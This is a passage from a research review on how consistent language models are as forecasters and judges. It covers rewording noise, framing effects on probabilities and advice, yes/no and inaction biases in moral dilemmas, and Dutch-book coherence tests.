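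persistent gap² = average over items of r̄ᵢ² − (rewording noise²) / 3

The subtraction is needed because an average of three noisy gaps still contains a third of the noise variance. If a model's gaps on an item are 0.5, −0.4 and −0.1, they average zero, so the formulas attribute them entirely to noise. If a second model's gaps are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, they average 0.3 and vary little, so nearly all of that inconsistency is persistent. A test that used only the first wording would have ranked the first model as worse.

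| Model | Mean gap, first wording | Persistent gap (95% interval) | Rewording noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.50 | 4,400 |
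| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.64 | 1,100 |

The persistent gap gives extra weight to large gaps. DeepSeek V4-Pro is almost exact on most items but far off on a few, so its persistent gap is larger than its mean gap.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are close to coherent. Their direct and assembled answers differ on average by 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. Only GPT-6.1 Sol has a statistically detectable persistent gap, which is small, but the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is wide enough to include a gap of the same size.

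GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have the same mean gap and nearly the same noise. GLM's gaps mostly scatter around zero as the wording changes, so averaging several answers should remove much of the inconsistency. Gemini's gaps scatter around nonzero values, which asking again would not remove. However, the two intervals overlap considerably, so confirming this difference would require more items.

Most of the persistent inconsistency between direct and assembled answers varied from item to item, so no fixed adjustment would correct it. On average, Claude Haiku 5.5's direct answers were somewhat higher than its assembled ones, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's were somewhat lower. The gaps were close to zero on simple problems that stated every probability. They were largest when the evidence was verbal ("most sources are careful") and the event required several linked claims to be true. On those items,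 the mean gap was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Claude.

A larger gap also tends to mean a less accurate direct answer. Within each model, direct answers with gaps above 0.5 were two to five times as far from the true probability as those with gaps below 0.1. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since two answers that are far apart can't both be right. For every model, the assembled answer was closer to the truth than the direct answer less than half the time.

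Potash's "rewording noise" combines the effect of rewording with ordinary variation between runs, so it isn't the same as the effect of rewording in *JudgeSense*. Potash asked each wording only once, so we can't tell how much of the inconsistency came from each source.

### How much of the noise view survives

Noise can't explain the effect of rewording on a judge that almost always gives the same answer when asked again. The loss on coherence and factuality is too large, and Weng and colleagues found smaller effects of the same kind with wordings that people had confirmed were equivalent. When a judge chooses between two passages or two responses, the average loss of 3 to 5 points may be too small to matter, and noise could roughly explain it. Judges like DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM 5.2 change about a third of their coherence ratings when simply asked again, and nobody knows how much rewording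 adds to that.

The amount of noise also depends on the judge's temperature, which was 0 for most of these results. When Subasic and colleagues raised it to 0.7, agreement on identical prompts fell from a kappa of 0.89 to 0.39, about the same as rewording had produced at a temperature near 0. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini at the default temperature of 1, with 50 trials for each of 29 pairs of good answers. On average, 13.6 per cent of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on the same pair. The median was only 4 to 6 per cent, because a few close calls produced most of the noise. Norman and colleagues likewise found that verdicts were less repeatable on a harder set of questions (0.911 against 0.943), even at temperature 0.

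Yagubyan also compared majorities instead of single verdicts, which removes most of the noise without any subtraction. For ten of the questions, each judge gave 20 verdicts under each of two equivalent instructions, and the majority changed in a quarter of the cases. There were only 20 cases, and the majority on a very close question can change by chance, but the result is consistent with *JudgeSense*.

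These experiments make the noise view more plausible in one respect. A repeat baseline of 1.00 shows that a judge is consistent, but it doesn't show that the judge strongly favours the rating it gives. At temperature 0, a judge that assigns one rating a probability of 51% and another 49% will give the first every time, and a trivial edit may be enough to switch it to the second. Many of the coherence ratings were probably this close, since most changes were of a single point and the judges seldom matched the experts. In such cases the effect of the wording is arbitrary, even though the same wording always produces the same rating.

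Potash's persistent gaps don't refute Costello and Watts's model of random error either, because the bias the model predicts doesn't go away when the question is repeated. With an error rate of 0.1, the plant's true probability of closing, 0.307, becomes a direct answer of 0.346. The probabilities that the *Gazette* is careful or careless become 0.306 and 0.694, and the plant's probabilities of closing in each case become 0.191 and 0.399, which combine to give an assembled answer of 0.335. This gap of one percentage point would appear under every wording, and its size and direction would vary between items, as Potash observed. But it is only about 0.05 in log-odds, so random error would have to be much greater, or the items much more lopsided, to explain Gemini's gap of 0.28.

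### Longer reasoning and stronger models

Longer reasoning did not go with greater coherence in Potash's results. The two most coherent models reasoned least, while DeepSeek V4-Pro wrote over thirty times as much and came third. Because the seven models differ in many other ways, Potash also compared the three wordings of the same question within each model. Models were no more coherent under the wordings that drew out more reasoning. The correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.13, and every interval included zero.

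That finding covers only differences in reasoning length that arose on their own. Potash didn't instruct any model to reason more or less about the same question, and all seven models reasoned to some extent, so the result doesn't show that reasoning is useless. Whether reasoning helps judges is still an open question, because *JudgeSense* and Norman and colleagues both suppressed it.

Larger models are steadier by some measures but not by others. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that sensitivity to prompts falls steadily with size within a model series, but it tested models in general and not judges. *JudgeSense* includes three sizes of Qwen3, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Their losses on factuality were 0.060, 0.042 and 0.044, and on relevance 0.032, 0.004 and 0.036, so size didn't predict the loss. Yet the uncorrected agreement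 across wordings rises with size on all four tasks:

| Task | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.852 | 0.888 | 0.952 |
| Coherence | 0.560 | 0.576 | 0.704 |
| Relevance | 0.870 | 0.932 | 0.952 |
| Preference | 0.769 | 0.869 | 0.954 |

The larger models repeated their answers more reliably and gave fewer unreadable replies, which count as disagreements. The corrected loss is the better figure for judging the effect of wording. The uncorrected agreement matters more to someone who will ask the judge once and act on the answer, and by that measure the largest Qwen3 is clearly the best of the three.

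Newer models are often steadier too. The loss on coherence fell from 0.298 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.062 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and the loss on factuality fell from 0.100 to 0.016. The coherence loss fell partly because the repeat baseline was lower, but agreement across wordings also rose, from 0.688 to 0.840. Llama 4 Scout is an exception, since it did about as badly as the older Llama 3.1 8B.

The evidence for the strongest models is encouraging but limited. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no effect of rewording in Weng and colleagues' test, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent forecasters in Potash's. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as open models when the researchers altered individual words or added context, although paraphrases did relatively little harm. But *Brittlebench* tested models on answering questions, not on judging answers.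 Subasic and colleagues argue that newer judges have the same problem because GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 agreed poorly about summaries. However, GPT-5.1 could judge consistently across wordings and still disagree with GPT-4o.

*JudgeSense* includes no OpenAI models and few flagships, because the researchers dropped several over cost or speed. Its average losses describe small and mid-sized judges, which many evaluators use because they are cheap. These averages probably overstate the problem for the best models.

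## Do descriptions in terms of success or failure, gain or loss, shift judgments in one direction?

A new wording can raise one coherence rating and lower the next, and the losses in *JudgeSense* include both kinds of change. These changes partly cancel in an average over many items, but a shift that always runs in the same direction does not. If a forecaster regularly overestimates the chance of good outcomes, a school that relies on it will offer too little extra tuition every year.

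Words for success and failure could plausibly shift a model's judgments because they mark an outcome as good or bad. They might change the probability the model assigns to the outcome, or they might change only the advice it gives.

### Fourteen optimists and two pessimists

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested 16 models from eight developers on 60 invented scenarios about exams, small businesses, health habits, public policy and similar matters. In one, a student has attended most classes and reviewed the material for a final exam, but some topics still feel unfamiliar. The model gives the probability that the student passes, as a whole number from 0 to 100. In a separate prompt it gives the probability that the student does not pass. The researchers repeated each question five to ten times and computed

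score = success − (100 − failure)

They read a positive score as optimism, because the model then states a higher chance of success than its answer about failure implies. On this reading, 14 of the 16 models are optimistic, with scores from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. GPT-5.4 scores +10.0. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), are pessimistic. Scores were fairly stable across six languages. A model's score typically varied by 1.5 points between languages, compared with 7.2 points between models within a language.

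Another 15 items state the answer, for instance that a graduate programme admits 25 per cent of applicants. Every model repeated the stated rate on these items, and the average score was zero. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that the tilt appears only when a model has to estimate the probability itself.

Researchers trace the direction of the shift to post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a raw text predictor (the base model) into a chatbot. To test this, they compared 11 base models with the chatbots made from them.

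| Model | Score of base model | Score of chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +14.6 | +9.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.4 | −15.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | +16.1 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | +16.1 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −33.7 | +7.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −6.4 | +18.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.9 | +21.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −3.1 | +12.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.5 | +36.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | +8.0 | +5.2 |

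Post-training lowered the score of all five Qwen models and raised that of all four Llama models. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that Meta's training put more weight on helpfulness and Alibaba's put more on truthfulness. Some of the base scores are less reliable because the two larger Llama base models gave a readable answer only about 60 per cent of the time, and the Mistral base model only 11 per cent.

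Finally, the researchers warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and asked it to correct for this. Its mean estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0. By their calculation, this removed about a third of its +10.0 score, and they infer that a user can't eliminate the bias just by telling the model to correct for it.

### Why the score can't detect optimism

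Removing the brackets from the formula gives

score = success + failure − 100

The two answers now count in the same way, so swapping them doesn't change the score. A forecaster that gives a student an 80 per cent chance of passing and a 30 per cent chance of failing scores +10. One that gives the same student a 30 per cent chance of passing and an 80 per cent chance of failing also scores +10, even though its forecast isn't optimistic.

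To see what the score does measure, let p be the true probability of success in per cent. Let a be acquiescence, which raises the probability of whatever the question names, and let v be the valence effect, which raises the probability of the good outcome and lowers that of the bad one. Then

success = p + a + v

failure = (100 − p) + a − v

score = 2a

The valence effect cancels out regardless of its size, so the score measures only acquiescence, like the score Hwang and colleagues computed from yes/no verdicts.

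An example in Cho and Koshiyama's paper shows that a model's two answers cannot determine the valence effect, v. They imagine a model that puts a startup's chance of success at 70 per cent and its chance of failure at 15 per cent. The score is 70 + 15 − 100, or −15, which they classify as pessimistic, although the model gives success a much higher chance than failure. Solving the equations gives a = −7.5 and p + v = 77.5, so v depends on the startup's true chance of success, p. If p is 77.5 per cent, v is zero. If p is 50 per cent, v is +27.5 and the model is optimistic, and if p is 90 per cent, v is −12.5 and the model is pessimistic.

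The same thing happened in a real response, in which GPT-5.4 gave the student with the unfamiliar topics a 72 per cent chance of passing and a 20 per cent chance of not passing. The paper describes this pair as pessimistic because the two chances add up to only 92 per cent.

Cho and Koshiyama also report the average answers to the two questions separately, for six of the models. These figures contain more information than the score, because half the difference between the answers isolates the other part of the equations:

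(success + 100 − failure) / 2 = p + v

| Model | Average for success | Average for failure | Score | p + v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 46.7 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51.3 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47.3 |

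The paper compares each average with 50 per cent and concludes that Sonnet 4.6 underrates opportunities but is nearly accurate about failures. That follows only if the scenarios would succeed half the time on average, which nobody can know because they are invented. If the true average success rate were 45 per cent, Sonnet's answers about success would be only 1.6 points too low and its answers about failure 6.1 points too low, which would reverse the conclusion.

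The last column does allow a comparison between models. All six judged the same scenarios, so p has the same average for each of them, and any difference in the column is a difference in the valence effect. Gemini Pro 3.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both of which *OptimismBench* classes as optimists, have the lowest figures. Sonnet 4.6, which it classes as a pessimist, is slightly more hopeful than either. The models differ by only 5 points in this column, against nearly 21 in the score, and without margins of error the difference may partly be chance. Cho and Koshiyama themselves come close to this diagnosis when they attribute the score of GPT-5.4-mini to "joint inflation" of both answers and not to optimism.

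The warning experiment has the same problem. A model that followed the warning would lower its answers about success and raise its answers about failure. If it moved both by the same amount, the score would not change. The claim that the warning removed a third of the bias also compares two different quantities, since the 3.5-point fall is in an average answer and the +10.0 is calculated from the sum of two answers. If the average of 49.5 gave both questions equal weight, it would correspond to a score of −1, so it must cover some other set of answers.

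Post-training still clearly changes how much probability a model gives to whatever the question names. Qwen3 14B's two answers summed to 116.1 as a base model and 99.9 as a chatbot, so it became almost perfectly coherent on average. Llama 3.1 8B's sum rose from 101.9 to 121.9. The sum moved closer to 100 in five of the 11 models and further away in six.

### Random error and the missing evidence

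Costello and Watts's noise model predicts, as support theory does, that the probabilities of complementary events sum to 100 on average. The average sums for the 16 models range from 92.3 to 116.6, and each differs from 100 by more than chance would explain, so the scores are evidence against the noise model as a full account of incoherence. The true range may be wider, because the researchers reviewed any scenario whose sums differed from 100 by more than 20 points on average across the models, to check for lopsided wording.

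Random error of that kind could also accompany acquiescence, and it would be easy to mistake for a valence effect. With an error rate of 0.1, a true 80 per cent chance of success becomes an estimate of 74, and the 20 per cent chance of failure becomes 26. The two estimates sum to 100, but the forecaster looks pessimistic. If the true chance of success were 20 per cent, the same error would make the forecaster look optimistic. A test for valence therefore needs as many unlikely successes as likely ones.

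It also needs an estimate of p. One source is problems with a calculable answer that the prompt doesn't supply, like Potash's newspapers of uncertain reliability. The items with a stated rate don't work here, because a model only has to copy the number. Another source is real events that have since been resolved. If a forecaster's values of p + v average 58 per cent over several hundred projects, and half of the projects succeeded, then v is about 8 points. The projects must have ended after the model's training data did, or the model may remember what happened.

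An experimenter doesn't even need to know p if the event stays fixed and only who benefits changes. Rain on Saturday is good news for a farmer in a drought and bad news for a couple with an outdoor wedding. If the forecast data are identical, the question "How likely is rain?" should get the same answer in both stories. Any difference between the answers is 2v, since p and a are the same in each. In an earlier test of optimism, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) compared the likelihood that a model gave for an abstract person with the likelihood it gave for itself. That also avoids adding the probabilities of success and failure, but a person and a language model don't have the same prospects, so different answers could both be right.

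Nobody has yet shown that current models rate good outcomes as more likely than the evidence warrants. *OptimismBench* shows that most of them give too much probability to whichever outcome the question names, while two Claude models give it too little.

### Different advice at the same probability

Advice depends on more than a probability. Suppose a venture brings a benefit B if it succeeds and a loss L if it fails. Someone who cares only about the average result should go ahead when

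p × B > (1 − p) × L, or equivalently p > L / (B + L)

If the benefit and the loss are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent. A description could change the advice by shifting the adviser's estimate of p, or by changing how heavily the adviser weighs the loss, which moves the threshold.

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) largely removed the first possibility by stating the probability in the prompt. In one scenario, the user is considering putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The gain version adds a 60 per cent chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version adds a 40 per cent chance that it will not. Both end with "What should I do?". The model recommends yes, no or uncertain, and rates the risk of the action from 1 to 5.

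The 240 scenarios covered health, money, careers and legal disputes, and each gave a 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent chance of success. Seven models answered at temperature 0.

| Model | Recommendation changes | Changes between yes and no | Rise in risk rating under loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 2.0% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.5% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.2% | 0.14 |
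| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.2% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.4% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.1% | 0.12 |

The recommendation changed in 32.4 per cent of cases overall. Of these 2,153 changes, 1,301 went from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording, and 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain". These two shifts, which both made the advice less favourable to the action, account for 92 per cent of the changes. Only 0.6 per cent of cases switched between "yes" and "no", so a test that counted only those switches would have missed nearly all of the effect.

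The loss wording raised the risk rating in every model, by 0.285 points on average. Three people who didn't know which wording had produced each response also rated the risk as higher in the responses to the loss wording, by 0.27 points. They found those responses more directive too, so loss wording often makes the models firmer about saying no rather than just more hesitant.

The shift was smaller when success was more likely. The risk rating rose by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20 per cent, 0.29 at 40 per cent, 0.21 at 60 per cent and 0.11 at 80 per cent. A study that tested only likely successes would have found a much smaller shift.

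Repeated runs show that noise is not the main cause of the difference between gain and loss wordings. Zhang and colleagues rewrote the prompts for 32 of the scenarios in a conversational style and ran each version three times on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two runs of the same version gave different recommendations 7.1 per cent of the time, compared with 34.3 per cent for a run with the gain wording and a run with the loss wording. The loss wording raised the risk rating by 0.363 points, the same increase as with the original prompts for these scenarios and models. That increase is larger than the seven-model average, probably because GPT-4o-mini, by far the most sensitive model, supplies a third of the data.

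When the prompt stated both probabilities ("60% that it will, 40% that it will not"), the recommendation changed in only 6.7 per cent of cases, no more often than when the same prompt was repeated, and the risk rating no longer shifted. Telling the models to work out both probabilities and ignore the phrasing helped less, and the recommendation still changed in 22.8 per cent of cases.

There are two possible defenses of the models, both based on the idea that wording carries information. First, a user who mentions only the chance of failure may be worried about failing, and a good adviser might take that into account. This could justify more cautious advice, but hardly a higher risk rating. Second, a model might read each number as a minimum, which would make success more likely under the gain wording than under the loss wording. Stating both probabilities removes both this ambiguity and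 the framing, so the fact that this remedy works doesn't show which of them caused the shift.

We can't tell from the study which advice was better, because the startup scenario omits the size of the possible gain, which leaves both "yes" and "no" defensible. But it is hard to justify giving two users opposite answers because they worded the same odds differently.

The way a model leans in its forecasts also poorly predicts the way it leans in its advice. In a pilot with ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama asked seven models to rate how strongly they would recommend an action and, separately, its alternative, then applied the same formula to the two ratings. Llama 3.3 70B, which scored +13.1 on probabilities, scored −69.6 on recommendations, and five other models also switched from positive to negative. The researchers interpret this as caution about acting. But a score of −69.6 means that the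 two ratings summed to about 30 out of a possible 200, so the model recommended neither option strongly. The two low ratings need not contradict each other, because a sensible adviser might dislike both options. In one scenario, for example, the choice was between approving a plan for bike lanes in its current form and postponing it for further study.

### Moral choices and the word "no"

A moral dilemma can also present an option as either doing something or leaving things as they are. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with samples of 285 to 491 people. The models endorsed inaction more often than people did. Most of them also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the question was reworded.

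The technology news site 404 Media illustrates the second bias, a tendency to answer "no", with a person on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. Answering "no" to "Do you leave the meeting to help?" means staying, while answering "no" to "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" means leaving. Its article *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, in everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, such rewording moved people's answers by 4.6 percentage points and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points. The preference for inaction appeared in questions about helping others. The models chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required action, as people did, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it required none.

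Cheung and colleagues also attribute the biases to post-training. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had both biases, while the base model and Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments, did not. The direction of the effect differs from that in *OptimismBench*, where post-training made the Llama models give more probability to whatever a question named, whereas most of the models in the moral dilemmas were too ready to say "no". Training a chatbot seems to create biases whose direction depends on the task.

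A model may be biased towards "no" because it tends not to agree, because it favours the word "no", or because it favours whichever option comes last in the prompt. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these causes by asking ten newer models about 20 dilemmas, in 1.35 million trials. Huang asked whether the model approved of or opposed a course of action, with either "yes" or "no" listed first. Another set of questions replaced the two words with neutral labels such as A and B. Huang measured each effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1, in either direction, is the largest possible.

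Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning turned off had the largest overall bias, 0.91 towards "no". The word itself accounted for 0.70 of this and its position for 0.21, and with neutral labels the model showed no clear reluctance to agree. GPT-5.6 Luna's overall bias on yes/no questions was close to zero, but with neutral labels the model had a bias of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed, which is acquiescence in the strict sense. An ordinary test with opposite questions would have missed this. Reasoning reduced Sonnet's bias by 0.70 and roughly halved Luna's, but Huang found no setting that removed every kind of bias from every model.

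Huang's method uses the same algebra as the test for optimism. The average of a model's support for an action under the two opposite questions estimates its moral stance (corresponding to p + v), and the difference estimates the effect of the wording (corresponding to 2a). Huang warns that pairing the answers wrongly mixes the moral stance into the estimate of the wording's effect. *OptimismBench* pairs them correctly, but then treats the effect of the wording as a view about the outcome. Huang also found that the wording mattered most on dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided and hardly at all where it had a firm view, so a model can look robust merely because the questions were easy for it.

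The preference for inaction is harder to isolate than the preference for a word. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested eight models on 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road. In the first version, a friend will kill it humanely if the driver asks. In the second, the friend will do so unless the driver objects. The share of cases in which a model chose inaction in both versions ranged from 6.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0 per cent for Gemma 3 12B. Larger models did so less often than smaller ones from the same family. For Llama 3.1, the share fell from 49.1 per cent at 8 billion parameters to 11.0 per cent at 70 billion. Gemini was still inconsistent, since it chose action in both versions in 22.7 per cent of cases, more than any other model.

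These rates apply to unusually contested cases. The researchers started with 680 dilemmas, turned 657 into valid pairs, and kept the 218 on which a language model, playing philosophers of different schools, reached opposite conclusions. The average rate of double inaction was about 30 per cent on the dilemmas they kept and 12 per cent on a sample of those they dropped. In both versions of each dilemma, answering "no" means inaction, so a model that merely favours the word "no" would seem to favour inaction.

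Even a genuine preference for inaction may not violate description invariance. Asking a friend to kill a deer and declining to stop a friend from killing it are different acts, and many people think that starting something carries more responsibility than allowing it. Someone who thinks this can answer "no" to both questions about the deer without contradiction. Refusing both to leave a meeting and to stay in it is contradictory, because a person has to do one or the other.

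## Do forecasters contradict themselves across logically linked questions?

A forecaster can contradict itself in only one way on a question and its opposite, but other sets of linked questions allow more. Suppose a school asks how likely a student is to pass, to pass with distinction, and to pass if she attends a revision course. These answers limit one another. For example, the chance of a distinction can't exceed the chance of a pass. A dozen linked questions create too many such limits to check one by one, so researchers use a test borrowed from betting that covers them all.

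### De Finetti's result

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti published a test of coherence in 1937. It treats each stated probability as the price of a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens, and assumes the forecaster will buy or sell any ticket at its price. The probabilities are coherent if and only if no combination of trades guarantees the other trader a profit. Economists call a combination that does a Dutch book.

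Suppose a forecaster gives a student a 0.6 chance of passing and a 0.6 chance of failing, and is willing to bet at those probabilities. A trader sells it two tickets for 60p each, one that pays £1 if the student passes and one that pays £1 if the student fails. Exactly one ticket wins, so the trader collects £1.20, pays out £1 and makes 20p whatever the result. If the two probabilities had summed to 0.8, the trader would have made the same 20p by buying both tickets from the forecaster for 80p.

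Half of the theorem is easy to prove. If the stated probabilities fit a probability distribution, every ticket is worth its price on average under that distribution. Any combination of trades then has an average profit of zero, so it can't make money in every case. The other half says that every incoherent set of probabilities allows a Dutch book, and it follows from a standard result about linear inequalities.

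The profit in these studies comes from hypothetical bets against the language models. It measures how inconsistent their forecasts are, and a researcher can calculate it without knowing how the events turned out.

### From GPT-4 to a common scale

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) wanted a way to find errors in answers that nobody can verify. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 variants and took the median of several runs. The table shows how often each model broke a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

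| Check | What it requires | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances that women will and won't hold over half of US Senate seats in 2035 sum to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Different wordings of a question get the same forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | The number of people who have ever climbed Everest never falls from one year to a later one | 42.0% | 16.0% |
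| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) equals P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last row looks so bad partly because of the scoring. The researchers took the square root of the difference for Bayes' rule, so a gap of 0.04 between the two products was enough to count as a contradiction. In the negation check, the sum had to differ from 1 by more than 0.2.

Fluri and colleagues asked the identical question four times and found that run-to-run noise accounted for less than a fifth of the large paraphrase violations. They also told GPT-4 to write down the opposite question first and answer both together, which cut its large negation violations from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent. But its paraphrase violations rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent, so the instruction did not make it more coherent in general.

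Both models are now obsolete, and the scores for the four checks aren't comparable with one another. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the list to ten checks and put them on a common scale. They imagine a market that rewards a trader for moving a price towards the truth. If a trader changes the probability of what actually happens from *old* to *new*, the market pays ln(*new*/*old*), which is a loss if the trader moved it the wrong way. The violation is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee. For a probability p for an event and q for its opposite, it is

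violation = −2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

and the trader earns it by moving the event's probability to

corrected probability = √(p(1 − q)) / [√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

If a forecaster gives 0.6 to both the event and its opposite, each square root is √0.24, or 0.490. The corrected probability is 0.5, and the violation is −2 ln 0.980, or 0.041. If the event happens, the trader loses 0.182 by having lowered its probability from 0.6 to 0.5, but gains 0.223 by having raised the probability that the opposite would not happen from 0.4 to 0.5. The profit is 0.041. If the event doesn't happen, the loss and the gain swap places and the profit is the same.

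The scale penalises contradictions near 0 and 1 more heavily. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6, the sum misses 1 by 0.1 and the violation is 0.01, which the researchers use as their threshold. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss by 0.1, but their violation is 0.057, because the first implies about a 1-in-9 chance that the event won't happen and the second implies a 1-in-100 chance.

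OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, exceeded the threshold for inconsistency on 58 per cent of the negation pairs made from prediction-market questions and 56 per cent of the paraphrase pairs. It was therefore inconsistent only slightly more often when a question was reversed than when it was reworded. These rates don't show how much of the inconsistency came from either change rather than from ordinary variation between runs.

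Paleka and colleagues then tested whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and a forecaster that always gives 0.5 scores 0.25. The relationship between consistency and accuracy depended on the consistency check. Violations of the rule P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on prediction-market questions and 0.71 on questions made from news articles. Violations on negated pairs correlated at 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second, where the less contradictory forecasters were if anything less accurate. The study compared few forecasters, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

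### Fourteen questions about one return

Each of those checks compares two to four answers. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested all the constraints on a larger set of answers at once. They showed a model the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock, divided by their standard deviation, and asked about the next day's return. It could fall in one of four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, or 1 and above. These ranges form 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones: four single ranges, six pairs and four triples.

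The researchers asked about each event in a separate session. They did this for 100 stock-days (one stock on one date) and 15 models, and used a linear program to find the most profitable set of bets. A linear program is a method for maximising a quantity within limits that are all straight-line relations. Here it chooses a stake bᵢ on each event i to maximise

guaranteed profit = the smallest value, over the four ranges j, of Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)

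while keeping |b₁| + … + |b₁₄| at or below 1. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i includes range j and 0 if it doesn't, pᵢ is the model's probability, and a negative stake means selling. Without the limit on stakes, a trader with any guaranteed profit could multiply it endlessly.

The profit also equals the smallest ε for which moving each answer by at most ε can make them all coherent. A profit of 0.01 therefore means that at least one answer has to move by a percentage point or more.

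In one example, a model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0 and 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, but 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The probabilities of the two parts sum to only 0.7833. To profit from this gap, a trader buys a third of a ticket on each part and sells a third of a ticket on the whole range.

| Trade | Return from −1 to 1 | Any other return |
|---|---|---|
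| Buy the two parts for 0.2611 | +0.0722 | −0.2611 |
| Sell the whole for 0.2722 | −0.0611 | +0.2722 |
| Profit | +0.0111 | +0.0111 |

Here the whole gets a higher probability than its parts combined, which is the reverse of subadditivity and which support theory doesn't allow. But the researchers chose this example because it was particularly incoherent, so it isn't evidence of which direction is more common.

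The three numbers equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60, so the model may have counted how many of the 60 past returns fell in each range and miscounted by two. Incoherence fell when Andrews and Sarkar supplied the counts for the four ranges, and became much worse when they told the model to do the counting and then apply its judgment. If miscounting is the main cause, much of the incoherence in this test comes from arithmetic errors rather than from how the question describes the event.

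The average profit ranged from 0.0021 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. A forecaster who gave a probability of 0.7 to both an event and its opposite would produce a profit of 0.2. GPT-OSS-120B, from August 2025, was more coherent than the newer Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model ran with its provider's default reasoning setting, which may have affected the ranking.

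Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. However, the accuracy ranking is less certain than the coherence ranking. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence but only 32 in accuracy. The training data of several models may also have included the period they were forecasting.

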